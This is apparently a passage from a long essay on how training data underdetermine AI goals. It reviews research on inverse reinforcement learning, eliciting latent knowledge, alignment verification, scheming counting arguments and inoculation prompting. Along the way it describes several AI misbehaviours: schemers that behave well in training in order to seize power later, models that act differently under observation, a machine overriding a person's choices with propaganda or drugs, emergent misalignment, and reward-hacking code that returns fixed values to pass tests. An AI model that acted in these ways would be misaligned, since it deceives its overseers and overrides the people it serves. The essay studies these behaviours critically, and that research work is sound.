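These results all concern behaviour alone, and looking inside the decision-maker can sometimes help. In one example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and think, from her cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to please Bob by letting him win and think, from his confidence, that she will probably lose. These two rewards are exact opposites. If Alice were a computer program, we could tell which one she has by checking in her code whether she calls when her estimated chance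 of winning is high or when it is low. But this requires knowing which part of the code represents that estimate, and nobody has comparable knowledge of the human brain.

### Which ambiguities are harmless?

Most IRL algorithms avoid this problem by assuming a planner. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues work out what remains ambiguous about the reward if that assumption is correct and the data are unlimited.

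Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. Multiplying every reward by ten, for example, never changes which of two policies is better. Potential shaping is less obvious. It gives every state s a number Φ(s), and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′. Here γ is the discount rate, which reduces the value of a reward for each step of delay. Over the first two moves, the additions come to

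γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) = γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀).

The terms for s₁ cancel, and so do those for later states. In the long run only −Φ(s₀) remains, so the total reward for every course of action from the same starting point changes by the same amount.

Another ambiguity is harmless only while the environment stays the same. Suppose a shopkeeper can send a parcel by courier or deliver it herself, which is worth 4 to her. The courier is on time half the time. A timely delivery is worth 10 to her and a late one 0, so the courier is worth 5 on average. An algorithm that learns from her choices might assign 10 to late deliveries and 0 to timely ones. The average is still 5, so these values predict her choices perfectly. Then a new courier arrives who is on time 90% of the time. This courier is worth 9 to her but only 1 under the learned reward, so a machine that used that reward would have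 her deliver every parcel herself.

Skalse and colleagues prove that data from one environment can leave an action's average reward in another completely undetermined. If the action has different consequences in the new environment, then for any average we choose, some reward function fits the old data and gives the action that average there. The proof assumes that rewards can depend on an action's outcome, and it covers all the standard kinds of demonstration.

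Asking the shopkeeper to compare deliveries would show that she prefers timely ones, but comparisons may not show how strongly she prefers them. Suppose someone always prefers A to B and B to C. The three options could be worth 10, 4 and 0 to them, or 10, 6 and 0. A gamble with equal chances of A and C is worth 5, so it is better than B in the first case and worse in the second. People who sometimes make mistakes reveal more about these values than people who never do, because mistakes are more common when the options are close in value. However, this works only if the mistakes follow the assumed formula. A labeller who makes extra mistakes late in the afternoon will make the options look closer in value than they are.

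### When the theory of people is slightly wrong

No real person follows these formulas exactly. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask how far people can depart from an assumed model before the inferred reward goes wrong. If the model assumes that people always act optimally, any departure can make the inferred reward wrong. If it assumes Boltzmann rationality, the inferred reward still produces the right optimal policies as long as people take every action sometimes and the best actions most often. But it is only guaranteed to rank all policies correctly if the model has no error other than a wrong value of β. The full ranking matters because training often stops at a policy that is not optimal.

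None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount rate. A person might value a treat today at 10 and better health next year at 15, but count next year's rewards at half their value. Health is then worth 7.5 to her today, so she takes the treat. An algorithm that assumes a discount rate of 0.9 will infer from this choice that she values health at no more than about 11. A machine that uses this estimate to plan for her at the same rate will choose the treat, whereas with her true values it would choose health, which is worth 13.5 at that rate. This example assumes that her impatience is a mistake. If it is part of what she wants, the machine should not plan at 0.9.

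These theorems count any difference in the optimal policies or the ranking of policies as a failure, though Skalse and Abate accept that a nearly correct discount rate would presumably give nearly correct results. Their 2024 paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore measures the size of the error, using a distance between rewards that runs from 0 to 1 and equals 0 only when both rewards rank all policies the same way. Their analysis suggests that very mild misspecification can still cause very large errors.

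This describes what can happen rather than what usually does. The longer 2024 paper by Skalse and Abate cites experiments by Chan and others in which unrealistic models of behaviour caused large errors and more realistic ones reduced them, so better psychological models should help. Researchers have already built models of people who discount the future unevenly or dislike risk. Learning the behavioural model from data has been harder, and a 2019 attempt to learn the model and the reward in separate steps ran into serious practical difficulties.

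### Asking a system what it knows

Even people who know exactly what they want can approve of the wrong thing if they are misinformed. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate this with an AI system that controls the machinery of a vault protecting a diamond. The system predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, then chooses a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these sequences keep the diamond safe, but others let a thief swap it for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video looks the same.

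A system that can predict the video after such tampering probably represents the tampering somewhere. The owners could therefore train a reporter, an extra part of the network that uses the predictor's internal activity to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They can train it only on cases where people are sure of the answer, and at least two reporters would get all of those right:

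- The direct translator converts what the predictor represents into human terms.
- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions.

They give different answers only when people would be fooled. Both have the same loss in training, so the data do not favour either one. If some of the labels are wrong, the human simulator has a lower loss because it reproduces people's mistakes, much as the lesion rule reproduced the mistakes in radiologists' reports.

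Christiano and colleagues consider many remedies and look for a case where each would fail. One remedy is to have a person tamper with the vault and then label the results. Suppose the camera has 100 software flaws. The person exploits flaw 9, while an observer thinks to check only flaws 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that simulates the observer would give wrong answers in training. But a reporter that simulates a more thorough person, who checks all 100 flaws, would give the right answers in training and still miss an attack that relied on physics unknown to any human.

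Another remedy is to penalise complexity. The human simulator needs a model of everything a person uses to reach a conclusion, while the translator needs only a dictionary between the predictor's concepts and ours. The penalty therefore favours the translator at first. But the dictionary may grow as the predictor becomes larger and its concepts less like ours, while the model of a person stays the same size, so the penalty could eventually favour the simulator. Christiano and colleagues find a penalty on computing time more promising, because the translator can reuse results the predictor has already computed. They cannot rule out that some clever dataset would make the translator need less computing time than the simulator.

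*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* rejects a remedy as soon as one plausible case defeats it, so it does not show how often the remedy would fail. It also covers only plain facts, such as where a diamond is. A reliable reporter would give people accurate information to judge by, but would not separate their preferences from their mistakes.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes a more recent approach. It cites evidence that models often have relevant knowledge before they reliably express it. For example, language models can estimate whether their own answers are correct. The method is to train a model under oversight of varying quality, state that quality in the input, and then ask the model to behave as it would under an ideal evaluator. The model has to extrapolate because people cannot supply examples of ideal oversight. It could extrapolate to the truth or to what a very careful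 person would believe, and these differ in exactly the cases that worry Christiano and colleagues.

### Borrowing people's own assumptions

People often agree when they infer what someone else wants. Most friends who see the smoker pay for her course and then light a cigarette will conclude that she wants to quit and is finding it hard. The impossibility result applies to her friends as much as to a machine, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others probably want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions and suggest looking for a minimal set that would let a machine infer the rest from data.

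This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the result makes preferences unknowable. It resembles Norton's view of induction, in which local facts (here, facts about people) justify an inference that no general rule could justify. But people's agreement has limits, as the comparison of Americans and Indians shows, and people can also agree on a mistake. For instance, people are known to overlook some of their own biases.

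Language models may have already absorbed these assumptions, since their training text is full of people explaining one another's behaviour. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) offers modest evidence for this. It describes models trained to play the user of an AI assistant, with hidden evaluations, such as ratings, alongside the user's messages. The correlation for ratings improved consistently as the models grew from 4 billion to 27 billion parameters, and the largest came close to Gemini 3.1 Pro, a bigger model that had instructions but no such training. Models trained with ratings as the only hidden evaluation gave the best feedback but were the least realistic users.

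These results suggest that models can learn a good deal about how people evaluate things. But a model that only predicts ratings is a human simulator, and even a perfect one would give a false answer a high rating whenever the answer would fool a real user. A model might also be able to predict that the user would change the rating on learning the truth, but training still has to make it act on that prediction. After fine-tuning on insecure code, for example, GPT-4o began proposing that AI should enslave humanity, though it could presumably still predict that people would object.

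### Staying uncertain about the reward

A learner could also assign probabilities to many possible rewards instead of settling on one. It would then have a reason to ask questions and accept correction when those rewards favour different actions. This is better than confidently pursuing a wrong reward, but the learner still needs a behavioural model. If it gives equal probability to the rational and anti-rational explanations of the smoker, it expects a reward of zero whether she smokes or refrains. It can ask her, but her reply is more behaviour that both explanations can account for. Her statement that she wants to quit counts as evidence only if the learner assumes that people usually answer such questions honestly.

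Uncertainty does not always make a learner defer to people, either. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a machine that can either leave a person alone or override her behaviour, for instance with propaganda or drugs, so that she perfectly maximises some reward it chooses. The machine is 99% sure that her reward stays the same either way, and gives a 1% chance that, once overridden, she really wants whatever she has been made to pursue.

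Suppose that she achieves 10 units of reward if left alone. The machine could instead make her spend her life on something very easy, which would be worth 1,000 units on the unlikely hypothesis and 8 on the likely one. The expected value of overriding her is then

0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 8 = 17.92,

so the machine overrides her. Giving the strange hypothesis a probability of zero would prevent this, but not a related problem. If she makes mistakes and achieves only 6 of the 10 units available to her, a machine that knows exactly what she wants can gain 4 units by taking control and making her choices perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their formalism does not yet capture self-determination. The machine would leave her alone if it thought that making her own choices was worth more than 4 units to her, but it could not learn this from her behaviour without assumptions about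 how she makes decisions.

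## Does underdetermination make reliable alignment impossible?

We cannot tell what a person wants from their behaviour alone, and the philosopher Arvan (2025) makes a similar claim about machines. In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, he argues that no test or inspection can show which function a language model has learned, so nobody can reliably align it, that is, make its behaviour fit human values. The article, published in *Scientific American*, summarises his paper in the journal *AI & Society*.

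### Arvan's argument

The argument has four premises:

1. People can put a language model in endlessly many situations, because they can type any prompt and connect the model to almost anything.
2. Researchers can test only a tiny part of these situations. They cannot safely test some of them at all, such as a model having real power over humanity.
3. Whatever the tests show, infinitely many functions fit the results and differ elsewhere, and many of those functions are misaligned.
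4. Studying the network's internal activity only adds more observations from the same limited set of situations.

Arvan compares the function of telling humans the truth with the function of telling them the truth until the model gains power over humanity at the start of 2026, and then lying. Every observation from before that date fits both functions. The date has passed without any model gaining such power, but the example works just as well with a later date. Arvan adds that a misaligned model would have a reason to hide its goals and that models can tell when researchers are testing them, so he expects people to discover the misalignment only once the model can do harm.

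*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) discusses a puzzle from the philosopher Saul Kripke that resembles grue but concerns the rule a speaker or machine follows rather than the colour of stones. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 plus 57. You answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All your past sums fit both rules. The paper concludes that a model's training can explain why it uses a word correctly in familiar contexts, but does not by itself justify expecting the same use in every unfamiliar one.

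Arvan overstates his first premise when he says there are uncountably many possible prompts. If a model accepts up to 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are about 10^5,000 possible prompts, a finite number. But nobody could test more than a tiny fraction of them, so the overstatement makes no practical difference.

### Does the argument prove too much?

Every observation of a falling object fits the theory that gravity will stop next January, and an accountant's ten years of honest work fit the rule "be honest until the account holds a million dollars". If the existence of such alternatives made knowledge impossible, nobody could rely on gravity or on a colleague either.

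A defender of Arvan can reply that people have independent grounds for their expectations in those cases. Physicists have studied forces for centuries and have never found one that stops acting after a certain date. The accountant's employer has known many other people, including a few who stole. Nobody has comparable experience of large trained networks, and the experience that exists is not reassuring. The CoinRun agent, for example, seemed to seek coins until researchers moved the coin. A language model might also behave differently when researchers watch it, unlike a falling object.

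This is a good reply, but it changes the conclusion. Anyone who makes it accepts that background knowledge can rule out rival functions that fit the same data, which is how Norton dealt with grue. On this view, the trouble with language models is that people know too little about how training shapes them, and research could reduce that ignorance.

Arvan's remedy depends on the kind of inference he rejects. He thinks people can make AI behave adequately only in the way they make each other behave, through police, military and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad behaviour. But a model that has always responded to deterrence could be following the rule "respond to deterrence until I gain power". If he trusts deterrence because it has worked before, he must let other evidence about models count too.

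The fourth premise also overlooks a difference between networks and nature. Developers have all of a network's parameters, which determine its output for every input, whereas physicists have no such complete description of nature. Arvan is right to doubt some interpretations of these parameters. When researchers label a piece of internal activity "honesty" because it appears in a sample of honest answers, they are generalising from that sample. But a proof from the parameters can cover every input without relying on a sample. For example, if a network's last layer multiplies everything by zero and then adds 7, the network outputs 7 on every input, including untested ones. Programmers can likewise prove that a sorting procedure will sort every possible list. The question is whether anyone can prove something similar about alignment.

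### The limits of certification

Agarwal (2026), in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, treats a certificate of alignment as a guarantee and asks when one is possible. Let A* be a function that gives each system an alignment score from 0 to 1. A verifier examines a system and answers "aligned" or "unaligned". Agarwal considers three properties a verifier could have:

- **Soundness:** if it answers "aligned", the system's score is at least 1 − δ, where δ is a stated tolerance.
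- **Generality:** it answers "aligned" for every system that scores this well, and its verdict covers every possible input.
- **Tractability:** its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the system.

The paper's theorem is that no verifier has all three properties. Agarwal gives three arguments for it, each of which assumes two of the properties and rules out the third. Any one of these arguments would be enough, since showing that a verifier with the first two properties lacks the third is equivalent to showing that no verifier has all three.

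The best argument for impossibility is that checking a network's behaviour is intractable in general. For standard ReLU networks, checking even a simple condition on the output, such as "the steering angle never exceeds ten degrees", is NP-complete, so no polynomial-time method can handle every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Some idealised language models can simulate any computer program, and for those, Rice's theorem shows that no algorithm can decide every case, however long it runs. Real models have limited memory, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them, but an exhaustive check would still take far too long.

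Another argument is a formal version of Arvan's. A verifier that runs in polynomial time can try only finitely many inputs, and two systems can agree on all of those yet differ in alignment. This rules out a verifier that only samples a system's behaviour, but not one that reads the parameters, as in the case of the network that always outputs 7.

The remaining argument is about internal structure. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the internal activity but leaves every output the same. A layer of 512 neurons allows more than 10^1,166 such rearrangements. Agarwal argues that two networks with identical outputs can still differ in alignment, while a sound verifier has to treat them alike. The claim that they can differ contradicts the paper's own requirement that alignment depend only on what a system computes. Two networks that give the same output for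 every input will behave identically in any new situation. The paper's evidence that they can differ in alignment, including the CoinRun agent, concerns systems that behave alike in training and differently later.

The theorem still holds because the argument about running time does not depend on this step. Agarwal also describes what developers can achieve if they give up one property.

| Property given up | What remains possible | What it leaves open |
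| --- | --- | --- |
| Tractability | Proofs of simple conditions for moderate-sized networks | The time needed can grow exponentially |
| Generality | Proofs for a limited range of inputs | Behaviour outside that range |
| Soundness | A statistical limit on the rate of failure | Rare failures and unfamiliar inputs |

Limiting the range of inputs may not make proofs easy to compute, since the steering problem is still NP-complete under that limit, as Agarwal notes. Developers could instead accept a verifier that sometimes rejects a good system, which is a tolerable mistake if the aim is safety. The theorem also concerns methods that have to work on every network. A developer needs to verify only one network, and could design it to be easy to check.

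A more basic difficulty for language models is that nobody knows how to write "tell the truth" or "respect human values" as a mathematical condition on outputs. Agarwal argues that without an agreed A*, the claim that a system is "99% aligned" has no meaning. Developers can state narrower conditions, such as "never transfer money without a signed approval". Proving that a system meets one of these would be useful, though it would not establish alignment in general.

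### Confidence without certainty

People rarely demand proof before they rely on something. Suppose developers test a model on 3,000 requests drawn at random from those it will receive, and find no harmful answers. If the true rate of harmful answers were above 0.1%, the chance of finding none would be less than 5%. Infinitely many functions still fit the 3,000 answers, but the developers have evidence that the model rarely gives harmful ones.

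This method is weakest in the case that worries Arvan. A model that would seize power only when a particular opportunity arose might give no harmful answers before then, and no sample of ordinary requests contains that opportunity. Confidence about that case has to come from another source, such as an understanding of how training shapes a model's behaviour.

*Returning to ARC* is pessimistic about that understanding. It describes the available tools for controlling how models generalise as very crude. It also argues that training on behaviour cannot penalise a model for seeking reward for its own sake or for behaving well as part of a plan to gain power. Yet it estimates only a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. This estimate is a guess, but it is more useful than a claim of impossibility because evidence can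 raise or lower it. A risk of that size would also justify a great deal of caution.

### Counting the goals that fit

Arvan also concludes that misalignment is always far more probable than alignment, because many more misaligned functions than aligned ones fit the evidence. Other writers have debated a narrower version of this argument at length.

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith 2023) examines whether training might produce a "schemer", a model that behaves well in training in order to gain power later. Much of Carlsmith's case rests on a counting argument. A model that behaves well for its own sake needs a fairly specific goal, whereas a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, since nearly any of them would give it a reason to get through training. There are therefore "more" schemers that earn high reward than non-schemers that do, so other things being equal, we should expect training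 to produce a schemer. Carlsmith prefers a hazier version of the argument, in which there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we know why training would avoid it.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never generalise. They take the example of a network that learns to add two four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, and the network trained on only 992 problems. The number of functions that fit those problems is

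19,999^(100,000,000 − 992),

which has more than 430 million digits. The share of these functions that get even half of the other problems right is too small for standard mathematical software to compute. Yet networks trained this way do generalise to new problems. They learn something much closer to "plus" than to "quus".

Networks can represent functions that fit their training data and fail elsewhere. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do this. These networks scored almost perfectly in training but below 53% on a test where guessing scores 50%. Ordinary training on the same task led to a test score of 98.5%. Both kinds of network were possible, so the inductive bias of ordinary training must have favoured the kind that generalised.

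Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to each possibility when we have no reason to favour any. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's paradox to illustrate the problem. An equilateral triangle is drawn inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and then we draw a random chord, a straight line between two points on the circle. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle is not defined until we specify how to choose the chord. It is 1/3 if we choose the two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle.

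The choice of what to count matters for AI in the same way, because counting goals, functions or parameter settings could each give a different answer. An objector in the discussion of that essay replies that friendly goals would be a small share under almost any reasonable way of counting. The essay's defender answers that counting possibilities is a poor guide to what a selection process will find. Most possible DNA sequences for an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would probably produce one without legs, but evolution has repeatedly produced legs because it selects for them.

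### Does good generalisation rule out schemers?

Carlsmith agreed that counting is not a rigorous method, but denied that the success of ordinary networks settles the matter. Suppose a town has a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If all we know is that Bob ate at one of them, a Chinese restaurant is a sensible guess. We then learn that Bob went golfing last week, although the town has many more cinemas than golf courses. Counting would have led us to guess wrongly that he went to the cinema, but that mistake gives us little reason to change our guess about the restaurant.

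The addition example also fails to settle the question for a more direct reason. Researchers can see that training avoided overfitting, because an overfitted network would give wrong answers on held-out problems. But a schemer would answer those problems correctly in order to pass, so the evidence that networks generalise well fits schemers and non-schemers equally.

The same point limits what we can infer from CoinRun. Moving the coin in a few training levels made the agent's mistake much rarer, even though countless strange rules would also have fitted those levels. This is good evidence that training favors some of the rules that fit over others. But the agent did not know it was in training. An agent that knew this and wanted to reach the wall could have collected every coin until training ended.

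Belrose and Pope also question whether a model has a definite goal that training could get wrong. They cite the philosopher Jerry Fodor's puzzle about a frog that snaps at flies. Most small black dots in the frog's surroundings are flies, so evolution could not favour frogs that aim at flies over frogs that aim at dots. Belrose and Pope think there is no further fact about what the frog is aiming at, and that training only has to produce good behaviour in the situations a system is likely to meet. This makes talk of goals less mysterious, but we can still throw the frog a black pellet and see whether it snaps. Similarly, we can ask what a model would do if it could seize power, whether or not we call the answer its goal.

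### What each side needs to show

Both sides could agree to replace the count with a sum of weights, in which each goal's weight reflects how strongly training favours it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a goal's weight is 2^(−length in bits) and that the intended goal takes 100 bits to describe. Suppose also that 2^60 unintended goals would lead a model to scheme, each taking 150 bits. Their total weight is

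2^60 × 2^(−150) = 2^(−90),

which is about a thousand times the intended goal's weight of 2^(−100). If there were only 2^40 such goals, their total weight would be about a thousandth of the intended goal's. So a preference for simplicity does not refute the counting argument, but it makes the result depend on numbers that nobody has measured.

A model may also need extra bits to scheme. If recognising training and planning around it took 20 extra bits, the schemers' thousand-to-one advantage would become a thousand-to-one disadvantage. However, a highly capable model would already understand its situation and be able to plan, so it might need few extra bits.

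The same method shows why Arvan's infinite supply of rivals does not make misalignment probable. Suppose that making a truth-telling program switch to lying on some date takes 20 extra bits plus a code for the date. If no date's code is the beginning of another's, the weights of all the codes add up to at most 1. All these switching programs together then have at most a millionth of the truthful program's weight. But as with the scanner mark, a simpler substitute, such as "say whatever people will approve of", could outweigh the truthful rule.

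Anyone who expects schemers therefore has to show that training has a substantial chance of producing them, using evidence about training rather than a count of imaginable goals. Belrose and Pope have to show that whatever makes networks generalise also works against schemers. They briefly suggest that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would be bad at the long chains of reasoning that scheming requires. They also suggest that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to a subtle sign that it is free to pursue its own goals.

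Neither suggestion is decisive. A language model can write out its reasoning in steps, so it can follow a long chain even if it does little computation at each step. Language models can also learn to react sharply to small cues, so that changing one word in a request can determine whether they answer or refuse. The experiments on fine-tuning with insecure code add some evidence that training can favour broad, unintended behaviour, but those models displayed their misalignment openly, whereas a successful schemer would hide it.

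Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Their criticism of counting arguments cannot support so low a figure on its own. Even if the number of possible schemers doesn't show that scheming is likely, we still need a reason to think it is unlikely. That reason would have to come from which models training favors, where their evidence is weakest.

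### From missing guarantees to missing intelligence

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, also start from the gap between training and later use, but their conclusion is about ability. They argue that machines will never have artificial general intelligence, meaning intelligence as broad as a human's, because people and their surroundings are complex systems that mathematics can only partly model.

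Their main technical idea is ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over one long history equals the average over many possible histories. Their example of a non-ergodic process is a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability each round. Averaged over many players, wealth grows by 5% a round. But a player who wins once and loses once has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the original wealth after two rounds, so a typical player loses about 5% a round.

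Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life is non-ergodic in a much deeper way, in that it has no recurrent patterns for a machine to learn. They conclude that the usual guarantees in machine learning do not apply, because those guarantees require later cases to come from the same source as the training data.

They also answer two common objections. The first is that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain. They reply that the theorems proving this don't show that training will find the right function. The second is that a computer could in principle simulate a brain. They reply that, even so, nobody could measure the state of the brain's roughly 10^26 particles.

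They are right about the guarantees, but a system can succeed without them. The pneumonia network had no guarantee of working at the third hospital system, yet it did much better than guessing there. The gamble also shows that a non-ergodic process can be easy to learn. A player's wealth is non-ergodic, but the two multipliers and their probabilities never change. Landgrebe and Smith accept that this example is too simple to represent real complex systems, so their argument depends on the further claim that real systems lack patterns that machines could learn and use.

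They predict that uncontaminated tests will show that machines cannot cope with sequences of tokens absent from their training data. Taken literally, this is already false. The addition network was trained on about one in 100,000 of the possible problems, and language models fine-tuned to follow instructions in English can also follow instructions in other languages.

It is harder to tell whether models can handle much less familiar tasks, and Landgrebe and Smith have good reasons to distrust some of the evidence. SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of programming ability, used public problems that some models had seen in training. Leading models scored above 70% on it, but only about 23% on SWE-bench Pro, a newer test with code that was not public, when it appeared in 2025. The newer tasks were also designed to be harder, so earlier exposure to the problems does not explain the whole difference,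 and a score of 23% is still far from complete failure on unfamiliar code. METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol also suggest that it can do coding tasks that take people hours, though the results were not robust.

Landgrebe and Smith concede that flawed benchmarks do not prove their thesis, and that models continue to make more modest progress on tests designed to resist contamination. They also say that human brains respond well to situations nothing has prepared them for. People learn from a limited past too, so a changing world cannot by itself make intelligence impossible. To rule out machine intelligence, Landgrebe and Smith need to show that no trained system could acquire the brain's ability. The difficulty of writing down a complete model of a brain does not show this, since engineers have built networks that translate languages and predict protein shapes without one.

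## How can the missing assumptions be supplied and checked?

Engineers without a complete model of a situation can still add some knowledge that the training data lack, or test an assumption they had made without noticing. They can choose better data, give the model information about its examples, stop training early or inspect the finished network. These remedies all need background theory, but they differ in how much they need and how easily people can check it.

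### Data that separate the rivals

A film with a lesion but no scanner mark would distinguish two of the X-ray rules, but someone has to think of the mark before they know to look for such a film. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes a way to find the rival rules automatically. The method needs labelled training data and unlabelled inputs from the place where people will use the system.

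They train one network with two or more output layers, called heads. Every head must fit the training labels, and the heads' answers on the unlabelled inputs must be statistically independent. Suppose a fourth hospital, D, sends 200 unlabelled films. Half show a lesion, and the mark appears on half of the films with a lesion and half of those without. The rules "lesion" and "mark" agree on 100 of these films and disagree on the other 100, so one rule's answer gives no information about the other's. Training can therefore meet both requirements if one head detects lesions and the other detects marks. Rewarding disagreement instead of independence would be riskier, because one head could reverse the other's answers on the new films while relying on the same feature.

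The team then asks a radiologist to label the films on which the heads disagree most (one film would be enough in this example) and keeps the head that gets more of them right.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on bird photographs. In the training set, every waterbird had water behind it and every land bird had land. They scored each system on the combination of bird and background it handled worst. Two separately trained networks scored 34.8%, and using extra labels to pick the better one raised this only to 36.0%. Two heads trained to disagree scored 82.4%. The method also got more than 75% right on the paired digits and vehicles where ordinary ensembles had failed, while the other methods they tried did no better than guessing.

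How well such methods work depends heavily on the unlabelled inputs. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) varied how often the misleading feature agreed with the true label in those inputs. Lee and colleagues' method did best when the two agreed half the time, as at Hospital D. A similar method that rewards outright disagreement did best when the feature never agreed with the label. Moving away from a method's best case lowered accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. When the feature also matched the label on every unlabelled image, both methods fell to chance accuracy. Using the second-best network design and pretraining instead of the best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points, and training more than two hypotheses brought no meaningful improvement. A team can therefore use these methods without knowing which feature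 is misleading, but it has to find inputs where that feature no longer reliably matches the label.

### How many separating cases are enough?

A few separating cases in the training data may not be enough, as Langosco and colleagues found when they moved the cheese only a short way from the corner. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, offer a possible explanation from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that covers neural networks. With a large number of examples n, a Bayesian learner approximately prefers whichever solution has the lower value of

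n × loss + λ × ln n,

where the loss is an average per example and λ measures the solution's complexity. Suppose the intended rule has a loss of zero and a λ of 50. A simpler substitute has a λ of 10, but a few separating cases give it an average loss of 0.01. The learner will prefer the substitute until it has seen about 43,000 examples, even though every label is correct. Engineers don't train networks by Bayesian updating, so this shows what could happen rather than what will.

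One response is to train more on the separating cases. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) do this for a mouse that searches a maze for cheese, which is usually in the top left corner. Suppose the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of the mazes and the largest possible reward is 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops once the average score is within 0.01 of the best possible might never correct it.

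Abdel Sadek and colleagues add an adversary, a program that picks training mazes where the agent has high regret, meaning its reward is far below the best possible. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret in the unusual mazes, so the adversary picks more of them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if an agent's worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum, its reward is within ε of the best possible on any mixture of the available mazes.

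Ordinary training produced corner-seeking agents until about 10% of the mazes had the cheese outside the corner, while training with an adversary needed only 1%. But an adversary that could only replay mazes from the usual supply didn't help if that supply contained no such mazes. In a game with keys and chests, one adversary did worse than ordinary training because its estimate of the best possible reward, based on the best result so far, was inaccurate. The method also assumes that the reward is correct in the unusual mazes, where designers may have given it the least thought.

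### Relationships that hold everywhere

Another approach uses causal structure to decide which feature to trust. If a feature predicts the label because of how the disease works, the relationship should be the same at every hospital, whereas a relationship that comes from local habits will probably vary. In 2019, Martin Arjovsky and colleagues turned this idea into a training method called invariant risk minimisation. The method looks for a representation of the inputs on which the same final step gives the best predictions in every environment (here, each hospital).

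Suppose a lesion matches the label on 90% of films at each of two hospitals of equal size, while the scanner mark matches it on 98% of films at one and 88% at the other. The mark is right 93% of the time overall, so ordinary training would rely on it heavily. An invariant method would keep the lesion and reject the mark, because the best prediction from the mark differs between the hospitals.

This test relies on the assumption that the misleading feature's relationship to the label varies between environments and the intended feature's does not. Either part of the assumption can be false. The mark would pass the test if it matched the label on 93% of films at each hospital. The lesion might fail it if one hospital's radiologists labelled films more loosely, as at Mount Sinai. Someone also has to divide the data into environments that differ in a useful way.

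In 2020 two of the method's inventors, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, compared it and other methods with carefully tuned ordinary training on a set of benchmarks. Ordinary training often did just as well. This suggests that the assumption often failed to help on those benchmarks, though it doesn't refute the causal idea.

Later work by Lee and colleagues points to a more basic limit. They argue that any method that learns a single function, including invariant risk minimisation, cannot determine which of two features to use when both predict the training labels almost perfectly. When they tested two other single-function methods on such data, accuracy on the worst group was sometimes below random guessing. They conclude that these cases need some intervention, such as asking a person for a label.

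### Telling the model what its examples mean

Developers of language models can state some background theory in words. In October 2025 two groups published a technique called inoculation prompting, in which developers add an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour to the training examples, then remove it when people use the model.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, for example, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers to maths questions, all written in capital letters, and the model learned both habits. They then repeated the training with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before each example. When tested without the instruction, the new model answered other questions in English but still often used capitals. Training with an instruction about capitals instead produced a model that answered in Spanish without capitals.

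Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction works by making the unwanted trait less surprising. When a network learns to predict an answer, each example pushes it towards that answer in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability it already gives the answer. If Spanish has a probability of 0.001 without the instruction and 0.98 with it, the instruction reduces the push towards Spanish from 0.999 to 0.02. The capitals remain surprising, so the model still learns them. As further evidence, they first taught a model that an assistant named Alice writes in capitals. A prompt that relied on this association worked as an inoculation after that lesson but not before.

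They also applied the technique to emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that followed fine-tuning on insecure code. The single instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" almost eliminated the effect for three datasets, while the models still learned the narrow behaviour. One of the datasets contained only unpopular tastes in art, music and literature, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Nothing in these examples was malicious, so the developers needed a theory of how the model interpreted them to choose the right instruction.

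*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar et al., 2025) tested the same idea on four kinds of flawed data. In one case, every training example was a program that passed the test shown in the question by returning a fixed value. The instruction told the model to write code that passed this test and failed on other inputs. With two of the four wordings tested, the model solved more problems correctly after fine-tuning than before, presumably because it had learned useful things such as code syntax without learning to cheat.

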